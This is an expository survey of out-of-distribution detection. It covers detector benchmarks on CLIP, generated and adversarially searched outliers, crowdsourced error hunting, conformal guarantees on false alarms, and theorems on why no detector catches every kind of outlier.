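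They ran seven detectors on 17 collections of ordinary images, using a model called CLIP. The table gives results for four of the detectors on five of the collections. Each figure is the percentage of outliers a detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary images, so random guessing would give 95%.

| Ordinary images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (objects) | 75% | 61% | 96% | 47% |
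| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 61% | 98% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 65% | 83% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24% | 32% | 0% | 70% |
| Mean of 16 collections | 51% | 56% | 35% | 37% |
| Worst of 16 collections | 100% | 98% | 96% | 89% |

The means and worst cases leave out one collection of textures, because the outliers paired with it included some of its own images. Each of the seven detectors missed more than 80% of outliers for at least one collection. Mahalanobis, which measures an image's distance from the ordinary images in the model's internal representation, had the lowest average miss rate over the 16 collections. But it did no better than guessing on ImageNet-1K, the usual benchmark for such detectors, so a user who relied on that benchmark would have rejected it.

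Replacing CLIP with another vision-language model can also change which detector performs best. De la Jara and colleagues compared five detectors on three models in 13 settings, and the best detector differed between models in seven of those settings. Most of the best detectors led by more than chance would explain.

They trace the reversals to two properties of the match scores. The first, which they call level, is how well the image matches its best class name. The second, sharpness, is how far that match stands out from the average match over all the names. Suppose there are three class names, and three images get these scores:

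| Image | Scores for the three names | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

MaxLogit uses only the highest score, so it cannot distinguish A from C. MCM applies softmax, which depends only on the gaps between scores, so it cannot distinguish A from B. MaxLogit is therefore better when ordinary images differ from the outliers in the level of their scores, and MCM is better when they differ in the gaps between scores.

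With bird species, the overall strength of the match between an image and the class names matters most. A photograph of a bird presumably matches many of the names fairly well, so no name stands out much, but a picture of anything else matches them all badly. MaxLogit missed 2% of outliers on this task, and MCM missed 23%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand varied class names, an ordinary image usually matches one name far more closely than the others, and MCM did better. Satellite pictures match none of their class names sharply, so MCM had almost no signal to use.

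NegLabel adds thousands of words from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and flags an image that matches those words better than the class names. This helps only if the added words cover the outliers. Compared with MCM, NegLabel cut the miss rate by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 38 points on handwritten digits. It chose nearly the same words each time, so the results probably differed because the words covered one set of outliers better than the other.

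This explanation is convincing because it follows from the formulas and fits most of the results. The individual miss rates are less reliable. For most of the collections, De la Jara and colleagues used the same pool of outliers and did not remove images that showed the ordinary classes. They call these tests stress tests rather than strict tests of novelty. The pool includes SSB-hard, as do the near outliers of Krumpl and colleagues. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet classes in 42% of the SSB-hard images they checked, so some of the misses on ImageNet were probably correct decisions.

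De la Jara and colleagues also propose a remedy for poor transfer. Their guard converts the level, the sharpness and the detector's score into percentiles of the ordinary data, and flags an image if any of the three is too low. With CLIP, it cut MCM's average miss rate on five standard tasks from 43% to 31% and improved the result on every task. However, they had developed the guard on those same tasks with CLIP. When they froze its design and applied it to two other models, the average improved for both, but five of the ten individual results got worse.

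### What counts as unseen for a model trained on the web?

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, which very likely included most of the things that testers use as outliers, such as doughnuts and fur seals. An outlier for a detector based on CLIP is usually something missing from the user's list of names, not from the training data. The definition at the start compares a case with the distribution of the training data, so by that definition many of these test images may not be OOD.

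The word "unseen" can therefore mean that an image was absent from the model's original training, from the list of ordinary classes, or from the data used to set up the detector. Testers can usually guarantee only the last two. Even public collections can overlap. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both ImageNet and Places, so it would count as ordinary in one and as an outlier in the other. They also measured how close images lie to one another in CLIP. At a cut-off that kept 95% of fresh ImageNet images, at least 93% of the images from each of four traditional outlier sets also passed. This simple similarity check shows that the traditional outliers are not very foreign to the model, but it did not test any of the seven detectors.

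Bitterwolf and colleagues tested models first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. This training generally improved detection, but not noticeably more for outliers that appear in the collection than for others. If detection had improved more for familiar outliers, tests that use them would overstate how well a detector handles truly new ones.

A detector can miss a class that its network saw in early training, as happened with the Galápagos fur seal. A classifier trained on the larger collection correctly labelled 92% of the fur seals. The best detector on NINCO used the same type of network with the same early training, but missed 98% of them. The network had evidently had the information needed to tell a fur seal from a sea lion, but after further training on a thousand classes, the detector did not use it.

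These results come from a model whose early training data are public. Hofmann and colleagues note that the training data of large language models are often secret and extremely broad, and that training happens in several phases, so it is unclear which distribution counts as ordinary. A tester can't show that a text is new to such a model without knowing what the model was trained on. Pictures or texts about things that did not exist when training ended would be safer outliers, though even these may closely resemble older material.

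### From known sets to unforeseen cases

These studies tested different kinds of transfer. Shafaei and colleagues changed the outliers between tuning and scoring. Krumpl and colleagues changed how the model was trained, and De la Jara and colleagues mostly changed the ordinary data while keeping the outliers fixed. A detector for a given product usually has one model and one kind of ordinary data, so a reversal caused by switching from birds to satellite pictures need not worry its users. The relevant evidence for them is the variation in miss rate between sets of outliers, which is also large.

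These failures refute the claim that a good result on chosen outliers guarantees a good result on others, because detectors with good averages on photographs let black images through. Successes could not prove the claim, because every outlier set in these studies is a public collection that someone gathered, labelled and judged to be different from the ordinary data. A detector that did well on all of them would have shown only that it handles outliers people collect.

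Results on the public sets also do not clearly show whether detectors would do better or worse on unforeseen cases. Some sets are deliberately harder than average. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images that a standard network assigned to a wrong class with high confidence. Other sets are so different from the ordinary images that most detectors identify them easily. A benchmark's average score depends on how many sets of each kind it happens to include.

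The spread between known sets may be more useful than their average. In AP-OOD's translation test, the miss rates on the eight sets of outlier texts have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. A forecast for a ninth set of the same sort would have to allow for at least that much variation, and one for a kind of text nobody had thought of would have to allow for more, because the eight sets don't show how far such a text might differ from them.

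## Can people or algorithms search for failures nobody has described?

Every outlier set discussed so far was fixed before anyone tested a detector on it. A tester can instead define a large space of possible cases and search it for ones the detector misses, without imagining them beforehand. Researchers have done this by training networks to generate outliers, looking for the outliers a detector accepts most readily, and having people or algorithms look for confident errors in real data.

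### Generating outliers from a definition

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues define a near outlier as an image that looks like the training images but belongs to none of their classes. To generate such images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

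1. The image-making network learns to produce images that the other network cannot distinguish from the training images.
2. A penalty grows with the visible difference between the generated images and the training images, as measured by a separate vision network.
3. A reward grows with the disagreement among several classifiers about what a generated image shows.
4. After training, a filter keeps only images whose disagreement lies within a fixed band, which removes both ordinary images and very strange ones.

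The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy is high when a prediction is spread over many classes. With two classifiers, the result is 0.69 if one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", because their average prediction is evenly split, and 0 if both are certain of "cat".

On ImageNet-1K, the generated images, mostly jumbled patches of familiar objects, were harder to detect than those in ImageNet-O, a standard test set. Four versions of a vision transformer had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.85 on the generated images and between 0.85 and 0.91 on ImageNet-O, but they ranked in the same order on both. Mukhoti and colleagues found broadly the same rankings elsewhere and suggest that testers may not need real outliers.

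That suggestion assumes, as they acknowledge, that the standard sets indicate how detectors perform in the real world. If the generated images are validated by their agreement with the standard sets, they cannot show what those sets leave out. The definition also excludes an important kind of failure, in which all the classifiers make the same mistake. If every classifier has learned to rely on colour, all of them will confidently call a white dog a cat. Their disagreement will be close to 0, so the filter will discard the picture as ordinary.

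### Looking for the worst case

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues searched for a detector's weaknesses. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10, and the outliers were variations on the house numbers of SVHN. They searched three spaces of variations in the same way. In the first, they moved, turned and stretched a picture; in the second, they changed its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue; and in the third, a GAN trained on images of house numbers turned any list of 64 numbers into a new picture.

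1. Start at a random setting, generate the picture, and record the detector's score.
2. Change the setting slightly at random and score the new picture.
3. If the new picture scores as more ordinary, move to it. If it scores as stranger by an amount *d*, move to it anyway with probability e⁻ᵈ.
4. After 2,000 steps, keep the picture that scored as most ordinary.

The search occasionally moves in the wrong direction so that it can leave a dead end. Scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary images, and if a possible step would make the score one standard deviation worse, the search takes it 37% of the time. With 5,000 searches per space, each detector scored about ten million images.

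The table gives AUROCs for five detectors that scored almost the same on the usual test. It includes results from a separate search that could change each pixel by at most 1% of its range. In every column except the first, the outliers are the most deceptive pictures found, so an AUROC of 0.5 no longer corresponds to guessing.

| Detector | Original house numbers | Tiny pixel changes | Moved or stretched | Recoloured | Newly generated |
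|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

The best detector depends on the space being searched. ATOM, whose training included small adversarial changes, held up almost perfectly against tiny pixel changes but not against newly generated house numbers. CSI held up against the generated house numbers but not against the pixel changes. Yoon and colleagues think CSI also resisted moved and recoloured pictures because its training probably used similar transformations, which would make those variations less novel for it than for the other detectors. When they replaced the house numbers with celebrity faces, CSI's AUROC for newly generated pictures was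 0.484, well below ATOM's 0.771.

Detectors built on different principles, such as CSI and outlier exposure, mostly caught each other's worst cases. This is a good reason to run two such detectors together, but the search did not target both at once. A search that did might have found pictures that neither would catch.

### Paying people to find errors

The workers in *Beat the Machine* searched the web, a much larger space than the variations on a set of house numbers. Attenberg and colleagues explain that ordinary checking is slow because fewer than one web page in a thousand contains hate speech. If a filter misses 5% of those pages, a checker has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and will come across about 1,000 false alarms along the way.

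Workers earned one cent for every five pages submitted and up to 50 cents for each error. They saw the filter's classification immediately, and trusted judges later checked the page. For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% in the random check mentioned earlier. For an adult-content filter, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the filter had been fully confident that the page was harmless.

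The cases the workers found had something in common, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well. But that model did poorly on the errors from the random check, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' cases, so each search had mostly missed what the other found.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. An algorithm first summarises the model's confident predictions as simple rules, and workers then look for cases that break a rule. This should make the search quicker, but it directs workers to failures that the rules can express.

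### Letting an algorithm choose where to look

In the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues, an algorithm picks cases from a fixed pool, and a person only has to give the right label for each. The pool contains inputs that the model assigned to one important class with more than 65% confidence, and the algorithm can request labels for up to 20% of them. It first groups inputs with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats choosing among the groups as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

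At each step, the algorithm chooses the group with the highest sum of the share of queries there that have found errors and a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer queries. Suppose it has made 100 queries, including 50 in group A that found 20 errors and 5 in group B that found 1. If we ignore query costs and a correction for shrinking groups, the bonus is √(2 ln 100 / *n*), where *n* is the number of queries in the group. Group A scores 0.40 + 0.43 = 0.83 and group B scores 0.20 + 1.36 = 1.56, so the algorithm queries group B next.

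They tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled subjective or objective, product reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. The training data for the pictures included only black dogs and no black cats. The algorithm soon stopped selecting white cats, which the model classified correctly, and concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs. It also did better than picking the images least similar to the training data, which is roughly what an outlier detector would do. So at least in this test, dissimilarity to the training data was a poor guide to where the model made confident errors.

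Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors concentrate in certain regions and that the available features can distinguish those regions. If the features can't, the algorithm does no better than a blind search.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that such a search is rewarded equally for finding a new kind of error and for finding another copy of an old one. On their version of the cat and dog pictures, the first five finds of even the best possible bandit strategy were mostly tabby cats near a cage. They proposed scoring a set of finds by how much of the pool lies close to at least one of them, so another similar tabby adds almost nothing. By this measure, their algorithm beat the bandit by 24 to 46% on four datasets. The comparison favours their algorithm because the bandit was designed for a different goal, but their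 objection extends the earlier point about perturbation families to searches.

All these searches were for a classifier's errors, but a tester could use the same methods on inputs that a detector has passed as ordinary. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) comes closer. It groups the failures recorded in a robot's logs into types and gives the types to a failure monitor. The monitor then recognised failures earlier, but it and all the methods compared with it did worse on 300 runs from a different building.

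### New generators

Image generators are much better than the GANs of 2022, and testers can now generate an outlier by describing it in words. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues did this in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) for robots that pick up and place objects.

1. The testers list changes that might matter, such as a new table colour or a person standing nearby.
2. An image editor makes four versions of each ordinary camera image with the change added, and a vision-language model picks the most faithful one or rejects them all.
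3. A detector measures how far each edited image lies from ordinary ones inside the robot's own network.
4. The share of images it does not flag serves as a forecast of the robot's success rate.

They checked the forecasts in more than 500 trials on real robots under twelve changed conditions. The average difference between predicted and actual success rates was 10 percentage points for one control program and 19 for another. Some results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one program's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference. This is unusually good evidence for generated outliers, because the robot trials confirmed what the detector's response to them implied. But it covers only changes that someone listed and that an image can show, which excludes changes such as making a box heavier.

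*ClimaOoD* (2025) offers more than 10,000 generated street scenes, covering six driving situations and varied weather, for testing systems that mark unexpected objects in a picture. The scenes also serve as training data, so detectors can again learn the quirks of one collection.

Much other recent work uses generators only to train detectors. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes training images near the boundary between two classes, pushes their internal representations across it, and turns the results into pictures. *GOOD* (2025), another such method, acknowledges that what its pretrained image generator has learned may limit the variety of its outliers. In *Vision Also You Need* (2026), a multimodal language model shown ordinary images and asked for distant outliers tended to propose things very similar to those images, so the method has it draft ideas from text first.

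Some worst-case searches are still limited to simpler spaces. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests detectors against attacks that alter an image only up to a set strength, much like the tiny pixel changes in the table above. ATOM's results in that table show that such a test can reveal little about other variations.

### Someone still has to define the space

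The earlier argument from meaning, that nobody can deliberately put an unknown unknown into a test, is weaker against a search than against a written list. It relied on the tester having to describe each kind of case, but in a search the tester describes only a space and a procedure. For example, Yoon and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector confidently accepts pink or cyan pictures as ordinary, and nobody had to suspect those colours beforehand.

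But the search could vary colour only because someone had made it adjustable. A search space is a known unknown, because its designers have described it without knowing whether or where it contains failures. A generator trained on house numbers will not produce a face, and a bandit algorithm cannot query a picture that is missing from its pool. Attenberg and colleagues' workers could bring in pages that no researcher had seen, but they were still looking for hate speech and adult content. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for weaknesses in language models, makes this limit explicit by defining its search over a stated class of candidate failure patterns.

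An algorithm could also propose the spaces to search. A language model has probably been trained on accounts of more kinds of breakdown than any test team knows about, and it might well suggest a magnet under the robot's table. The search would then be limited to what the model can suggest and the simulator can build. That limit is wider, but no easier to inspect.

A search space can be useful without being complete, because a wide enough space leaves little outside it. In the earlier formula for the overall miss rate, widening the space raises *p*, the share of future outliers that the test covers. This is the best reason to prefer a search to a short list.

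Nobody can infer *p* from the size of the space. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one of the broadest recent collections for testing which concepts vision-language models recognise. They fixed a list of 560 phrases in seven categories, from fictional things to unusual viewpoints, and then found or generated more than 47,000 pictures. Each category has exactly 80 phrases, which does not reflect how often such things turn up. Automatic filters then reduced the collection's breadth by removing every picture for 41 phrases from the harder of the two final versions. Doubling the number of phrases might raise *p* a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the system encounters in use.

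### How common is the worst case?

A search that aims for the worst case does not show how often a detector will fail. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.993 on photographs of house numbers and 0.169 on the most deceptive generated images. The 0.993 is probably closer to what users will experience if house numbers reach the system by accident, but the 0.169 is more relevant if an attacker chooses the images, because the attacker will also be searching for ones that deceive the detector.

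The same caution applies to the 27% error rate for hate speech, since workers chose those pages because they expected the filter to fail.

Testers can search for typical failures instead of extreme ones. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate varied and realistic failures of a self-driving car at a four-way intersection. Varied failures give engineers more problems to fix, but estimating a failure rate from them would also require knowing how often each traffic situation arises.

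### What a find proves, and what an empty search proves

A single failure found by searching can refute a claim that a detector catches every case of some kind. For example, one house number that passes as ordinary refutes "this detector catches all house numbers", however rare such pictures are. It does not refute "this detector misses at most 5% of house numbers", because a search aimed at finding failures does not show how common they are.

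An outlier found by the search must also be a real outlier. A search for outliers that the detector scores as ordinary will favour any pictures that really are ordinary, so even a few of these in the search space can dominate the results. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026), which generates difficult pictures for recognition models, includes two useful checks. People looked at 700 of the pictures and reported whether each showed the intended object, the model's answer, both or neither. The models also lost no more than 1% of their accuracy on generated pictures with nothing unusual in them, so the larger losses on altered scenes were not simply due to the images being artificial. Detector tests need the second check even more, since a detector might flag a generated outlier only because it is artificial.

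Finding a failure weakens a claim of reliability much more than finding none supports it. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 random pictures from a space and the detector catches them all. The tester can then be 95% confident that the detector fails on less than 0.03% of the space. But if the detector fails only when each of five settings lies within a particular tenth of its range, the failures fill one part in 100,000 of the space, and 10,000 random draws will miss them about 90% of the time. Such failures can still matter, because that combination of settings might be common on a particular street.

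Widening the search space makes failures harder to find. With two such settings instead of five, the failures would fill 1% of the space and the search would almost certainly find them. With the 64 numbers that control the GAN, random draws would have almost no chance of finding them. A wider space includes more kinds of case, but finding no failures in it is weaker evidence that none exist there.

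A guided search can do far better than random draws if the detector's score changes gradually on the way to a failure; otherwise, the search has nothing to guide it. The result also depends on the search method. Yoon and colleagues tried a simpler search that adjusted one setting at a time, and it got stuck, while their own method found a much more deceptive picture in the same space. A tester who used only the simpler search would have thought the detector safer than it was.

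A search that finds nothing is more convincing if the same method has already found known failures. Yoon and colleagues first tried their search on three older detectors that were known to accept blurred and single-coloured images. It returned such images, which shows that it can find large, simple weaknesses. A tester could go further and build small, isolated blind spots into a copy of the detector, then count how many the search finds.

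## Can any detector be good against everything new?

None of the detectors compared so far did best on every set of outliers, and it is mathematically impossible for any detector to do well against every possible outlier distribution. With ID data alone, a designer can guarantee a detector's false alarm rate but not its miss rate. Any guarantee about misses depends on an assumption about which outliers will occur.

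### What ID data can guarantee

A common way to guarantee a false alarm rate is to turn a detector's scores into conformal p-values. A p-value estimates how often an ordinary case would look at least as strange as the new one.

1. Set aside *n* ID cases that played no part in building the detector. These are the calibration cases.
2. Compute the detector's score for each of them and for the new input.
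3. Count the calibration cases that score at least as strange as the new input, add 1, and divide by *n* + 1. The result is the p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is 5% or less.

With 999 calibration cases, the detector raises an alarm if at most 49 of them look at least as strange as the new input. If the new input comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it has a 5% chance of being among the strangest 50. This probability does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. According to *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), the method is appealing because it works with any predictive model and any number of calibration cases.

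The 5% false alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets a user might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that all p-values from one calibration set depend on the same random draw. If the calibration cases happen to have low scores, every new input looks more unusual than it should. With 999 calibration cases, the actual false alarm rate will usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

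This shared luck also matters when a user tests many inputs at once. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that it invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values, but not the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The procedure does not limit how many outliers are missed. Suppose a user applies it to 1,000 inputs, with 999 calibration cases and a limit of 5%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is too large for the procedure to raise fewer than 20 alarms, so a single outlier would go unreported without violating the 5% limit.

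In the extreme case where the score is a random number that ignores the input, the detector still has exactly the promised 5% false alarm rate, but it misses 95% of every kind of outlier.

### Why misses have no such guarantee

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and a new source produces only inputs the detector accepts, but in different proportions from the ID data, such as one ordinary photograph over and over. The source has a different distribution, so its output is OOD by the definition given at the start, and the detector misses all of it. The proof applies to any detector with a fixed threshold, because every useful detector must accept most ID inputs.

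A camera that freezes on an ordinary frame is such a source. Each frame passes because nothing is wrong with it. A detector that compares successive frames would catch the freeze, but it must accept ordinary sequences, so a looped recording of an ordinary hour would pass.

Adding randomness does not solve the problem. The random score above catches 5% of every kind of outlier, and every detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches 5% or less of at least one kind.

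A frozen frame is arguably not strange, since the ID source could have produced it, so perhaps nobody should blame a detector for accepting it. But detectors usually also accept some inputs that the ID source would never produce, like the plain black images that several detectors for photographs let through. The proof covers both kinds of input. To separate them, a theorist has to assume that outliers never look exactly like ID cases, which raises the question of how much that assumption helps.

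### No better than guessing at any threshold

The short proof concerns a single threshold, but *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a result that covers all thresholds at once. If a score sometimes gives the same value to different inputs, there are outlier distributions that it separates from the ID distribution no better than guessing would, even if the designer knows the ID distribution perfectly. Any practical score that reduces an image to one number meets this condition.

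Their example uses pairs of independent standard normal numbers as the ID cases. The score is how improbable a pair is, which depends only on its distance from (0, 0). To make outliers, they take ID pairs and flip the sign of the second number whenever the two numbers have opposite signs, so (1, −2) becomes (1, 2). Flipping a sign doesn't change the distance, so the outliers' scores have the same distribution as the ID scores and the AUROC is 0.5, even though the two numbers in an outlier always have the same sign.

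A detector that checked for matching signs would do only slightly better. Half of all ordinary pairs have matching signs too, so even the best possible detector would catch only 10% of these outliers at a 5% false alarm rate. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector can be perfect when the outlier source can produce some of the same inputs as the ID source.

A second version slides every pair along its circle until the two numbers are equal. The score again does no better than guessing, but this time checking whether the numbers are equal would catch every outlier without false alarms, because two independent draws from a normal distribution practically never coincide.

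If a designer could specify the outlier distribution, the best score would be the probability of the input under that distribution divided by its probability under the ID distribution. A different outlier distribution gives a different ratio and usually a different best score. Choosing a score therefore means making an assumption, explicit or not, about which outliers will appear.

A less accurate model of the ID data can make a better detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath used a trained image generator as the source of the ID data, so they knew the true probabilities exactly, and briefly trained a second generator on 40,000 of its images. With celebrity faces as outliers, the true probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.96 and the second generator's probabilities gave 0.98. The difference is small and comes from one choice of outliers.

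Small errors in modeling the ID data can also make a detector fail badly. Suppose there are a million ID images, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers that the ID source never produces. A model that wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the outliers, spread evenly, would generate one only once in a hundred tries. But each outlier would have a probability of one in a million and each ID image slightly less, so a detector that used these probabilities would rank every outlier as more ordinary than every ID image. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think such errors explain why generators trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to their own training images. Their explanation assumes that the source of CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, which they find reasonable but acknowledge nobody can test.

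### A hundred measurements

In a simple case, it is easy to calculate how much worse a detector performs when the outliers differ from those it was designed for. Let each ID input consist of 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution. The table compares four detectors, all with a 5% false alarm rate, on three kinds of outlier. Each figure is the share of outliers caught.

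| The detector raises an alarm if | Measurement 1 rises by 3 | Measurement 2 rises by 3 | All 100 rise by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement 1 is far from 0 | 85% | 5% | 8% |
| Any measurement is very far from 0 | 35% | 35% | 14% |
| The sum of squares is large (chi-square test) | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| The average is far from 0 | 6% | 6% | 99.9% |

The detector in the first row raises an alarm when measurement 1 is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If that measurement has risen by 3, it passes 1.96 about 85% of the time. If measurement 2 has risen instead, measurement 1 is unchanged, so the detector catches only the 5% it would have flagged anyway.

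The chi-square test uses all 100 measurements, which makes it less sensitive to a change in just one. The sum of their squares is normally about 100, and it must exceed 124 to raise an alarm because it typically varies by about 14 by chance. A rise of 3 in one measurement adds only 9 on average. When every measurement shifts slightly in the same direction, the chi-square test catches half the outliers, and the test on the average catches nearly all of them. But if half the measurements rose by 0.5 and half fell by 0.5, the changes would cancel out in the average.

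Running all four detectors together doesn't avoid the trade-off. If each kept its own threshold, the combined false alarm rate would be well above 5%. To bring it back down, the user would have to make each threshold stricter, and each detector would then catch fewer of the outliers it is good at detecting.

The trade-off matters most for subtle changes. If any single measurement rose by 10, the chi-square test would almost always raise an alarm, so one detector can catch every kind of change that makes some measurement large enough. The test cannot detect changes that do not affect the measurements' sizes, such as the sign flips above.

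### Every test has preferences

The table illustrates a general result. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proved that every test has high power only in a limited set of directions, which is fixed in advance. High power means a high chance of detecting a real change, and a direction is a pattern of change, such as "measurement 1 rises" or "all measurements rise equally".

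Call a test's power minus its false alarm rate its gain, and let *α* be the false alarm rate. In each direction, take the largest gain for changes of size up to *K*. For any set of directions at right angles to one another, the squares of these gains add up to at most

*α*(1 − *α*)(e^(*K*²) − 1).

With *α* = 5% and *K* = 1, this comes to 0.0475 × 1.718, or about 0.082. A gain of 10 percentage points or more in one direction uses up at least 0.01 of this total, so no test can gain that much in more than eight directions. A test that treated all 100 measurements alike could gain at most √(0.082/100), or 2.9 points, in each. It would catch less than 8% of such outliers, compared with 5% for a test that flagged inputs at random.

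For changes of size 3, as in the table, the limit is about 385. This does not restrict the gains in 100 directions, because no gain can exceed 95 points anyway. With a million measurements the limit would matter again, because no test could have a power above 7% in all million directions. If there are infinitely many directions, the gain must be almost zero in all but finitely many of them.

Janssen studied a different problem from a detector's, which is whether a whole sample of *n* observations came from a given distribution. The deviations in that analysis are local, meaning that they shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* as the sample grows, and for these the limit is the same at every sample size. More data do help against a fixed deviation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, compares the share of observations below each value with the expected share, and will detect any fixed difference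 given enough observations. A detector that has to judge a single input has no further data to use. The inequality does hold for single inputs made of independent normal measurements, as in the table, but the pixels of a photograph are neither normal nor independent, so the table's numbers do not apply to image detectors.

The practical advice carries over better to out-of-distribution detectors. Janssen recommends that statisticians find out which differences the tests in their software detect best, and use knowledge of the application to choose among the tests. Even the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which people often use because it can detect any difference, is mainly sensitive to changes in the median.

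### When can a learner succeed?

A designer who cannot cover everything may still be able to cover everything of a certain sort. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, asked for which sorts this is possible. They imagine a list of possible situations, each pairing an ID distribution with an outlier distribution. The learner knows the list and receives ID cases, but does not know which pair on the list is the real one. If a share *π* of future inputs are outliers, the risk of a detector is, in its simplest form,

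(1 − *π*) × false alarm rate + *π* × miss rate.

Detection is learnable for a list of pairs if some method, given enough in-distribution cases, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk for every pair on the list.

If a detector must handle every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions, detection is not learnable, because some pairs overlap. When both distributions can produce the same input, the best decision depends on how often outliers occur, and ID data contain no information about that.

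Fang and colleagues show that, even with the overlapping pairs removed, detection is learnable for detectors built on ordinary fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7398 forms, and when any unseen image might be an outlier, a learner can classify with certainty only the images it has already seen. Fang and colleagues obtained similar results for AUROC.

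The outlook is better for far outliers. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues will eventually succeed on them if a minimum distance separates them from all ID cases, the possible inputs lie within a limited region, and the ID classes are learnable. Fang and colleagues leave the question open for near outliers. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

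*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of success. A learner succeeds uniformly if some number of ID cases, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair on the list. It succeeds non-uniformly if it always reaches a good detector eventually, but no fixed number of cases is enough for the whole list.

| What is true of every pair on the list | Non-uniform success | Uniform success |
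|---|---|---|
| The ID and outlier regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A known gap separates the two regions | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and either the ID or the outlier density changes gradually | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region, and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No |

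A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. The two rows on convex regions apply to two or more dimensions. In the first, the learner can safely accept everything that lies between its training cases, but it may still reject nearly all new ID cases. For example, if nearly all ID cases lie on the edge of a circle, the space between any finite number of them contains almost none of that edge. Requiring the ID distribution to have a density rules this out, because the edge has no area and would therefore have zero probability.

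Two of these assumptions look alike but lead to opposite results. If we assume only that ID cases and outliers do not overlap, an outlier can still be arbitrarily close to an ID case, so the learner can infer nothing about an input it has not seen. Assuming a gap of known width between them rules out outliers within that distance of any training case.

### The most cautious learner

The positive results mostly come from one idea, which Garov and Chaudhuri call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. The learner considers every pair on the list that could have produced its training cases, and rejects any input that could be an outlier in at least one of them. If the real pair is on the list, this learner never misses an outlier.

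If the gap is known, a simplified version of the learner accepts everything within that distance of a training case. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the gap is 2, and the training cases are 10, 11 and 15. The learner accepts everything from 8 to 17. It would flag an ordinary case at 20, but more training data would probably include something near 20 and correct the error.

The cautious learner fixes the miss rate at zero but can raise any number of false alarms until enough ID data have arrived, whereas conformal p-values fix the false alarm rate but do not limit the miss rate. Conformal p-values need calibration cases, which a designer can obtain, but the cautious learner's guarantee depends on an assumption about outliers, the width of the gap, that ID data cannot confirm.

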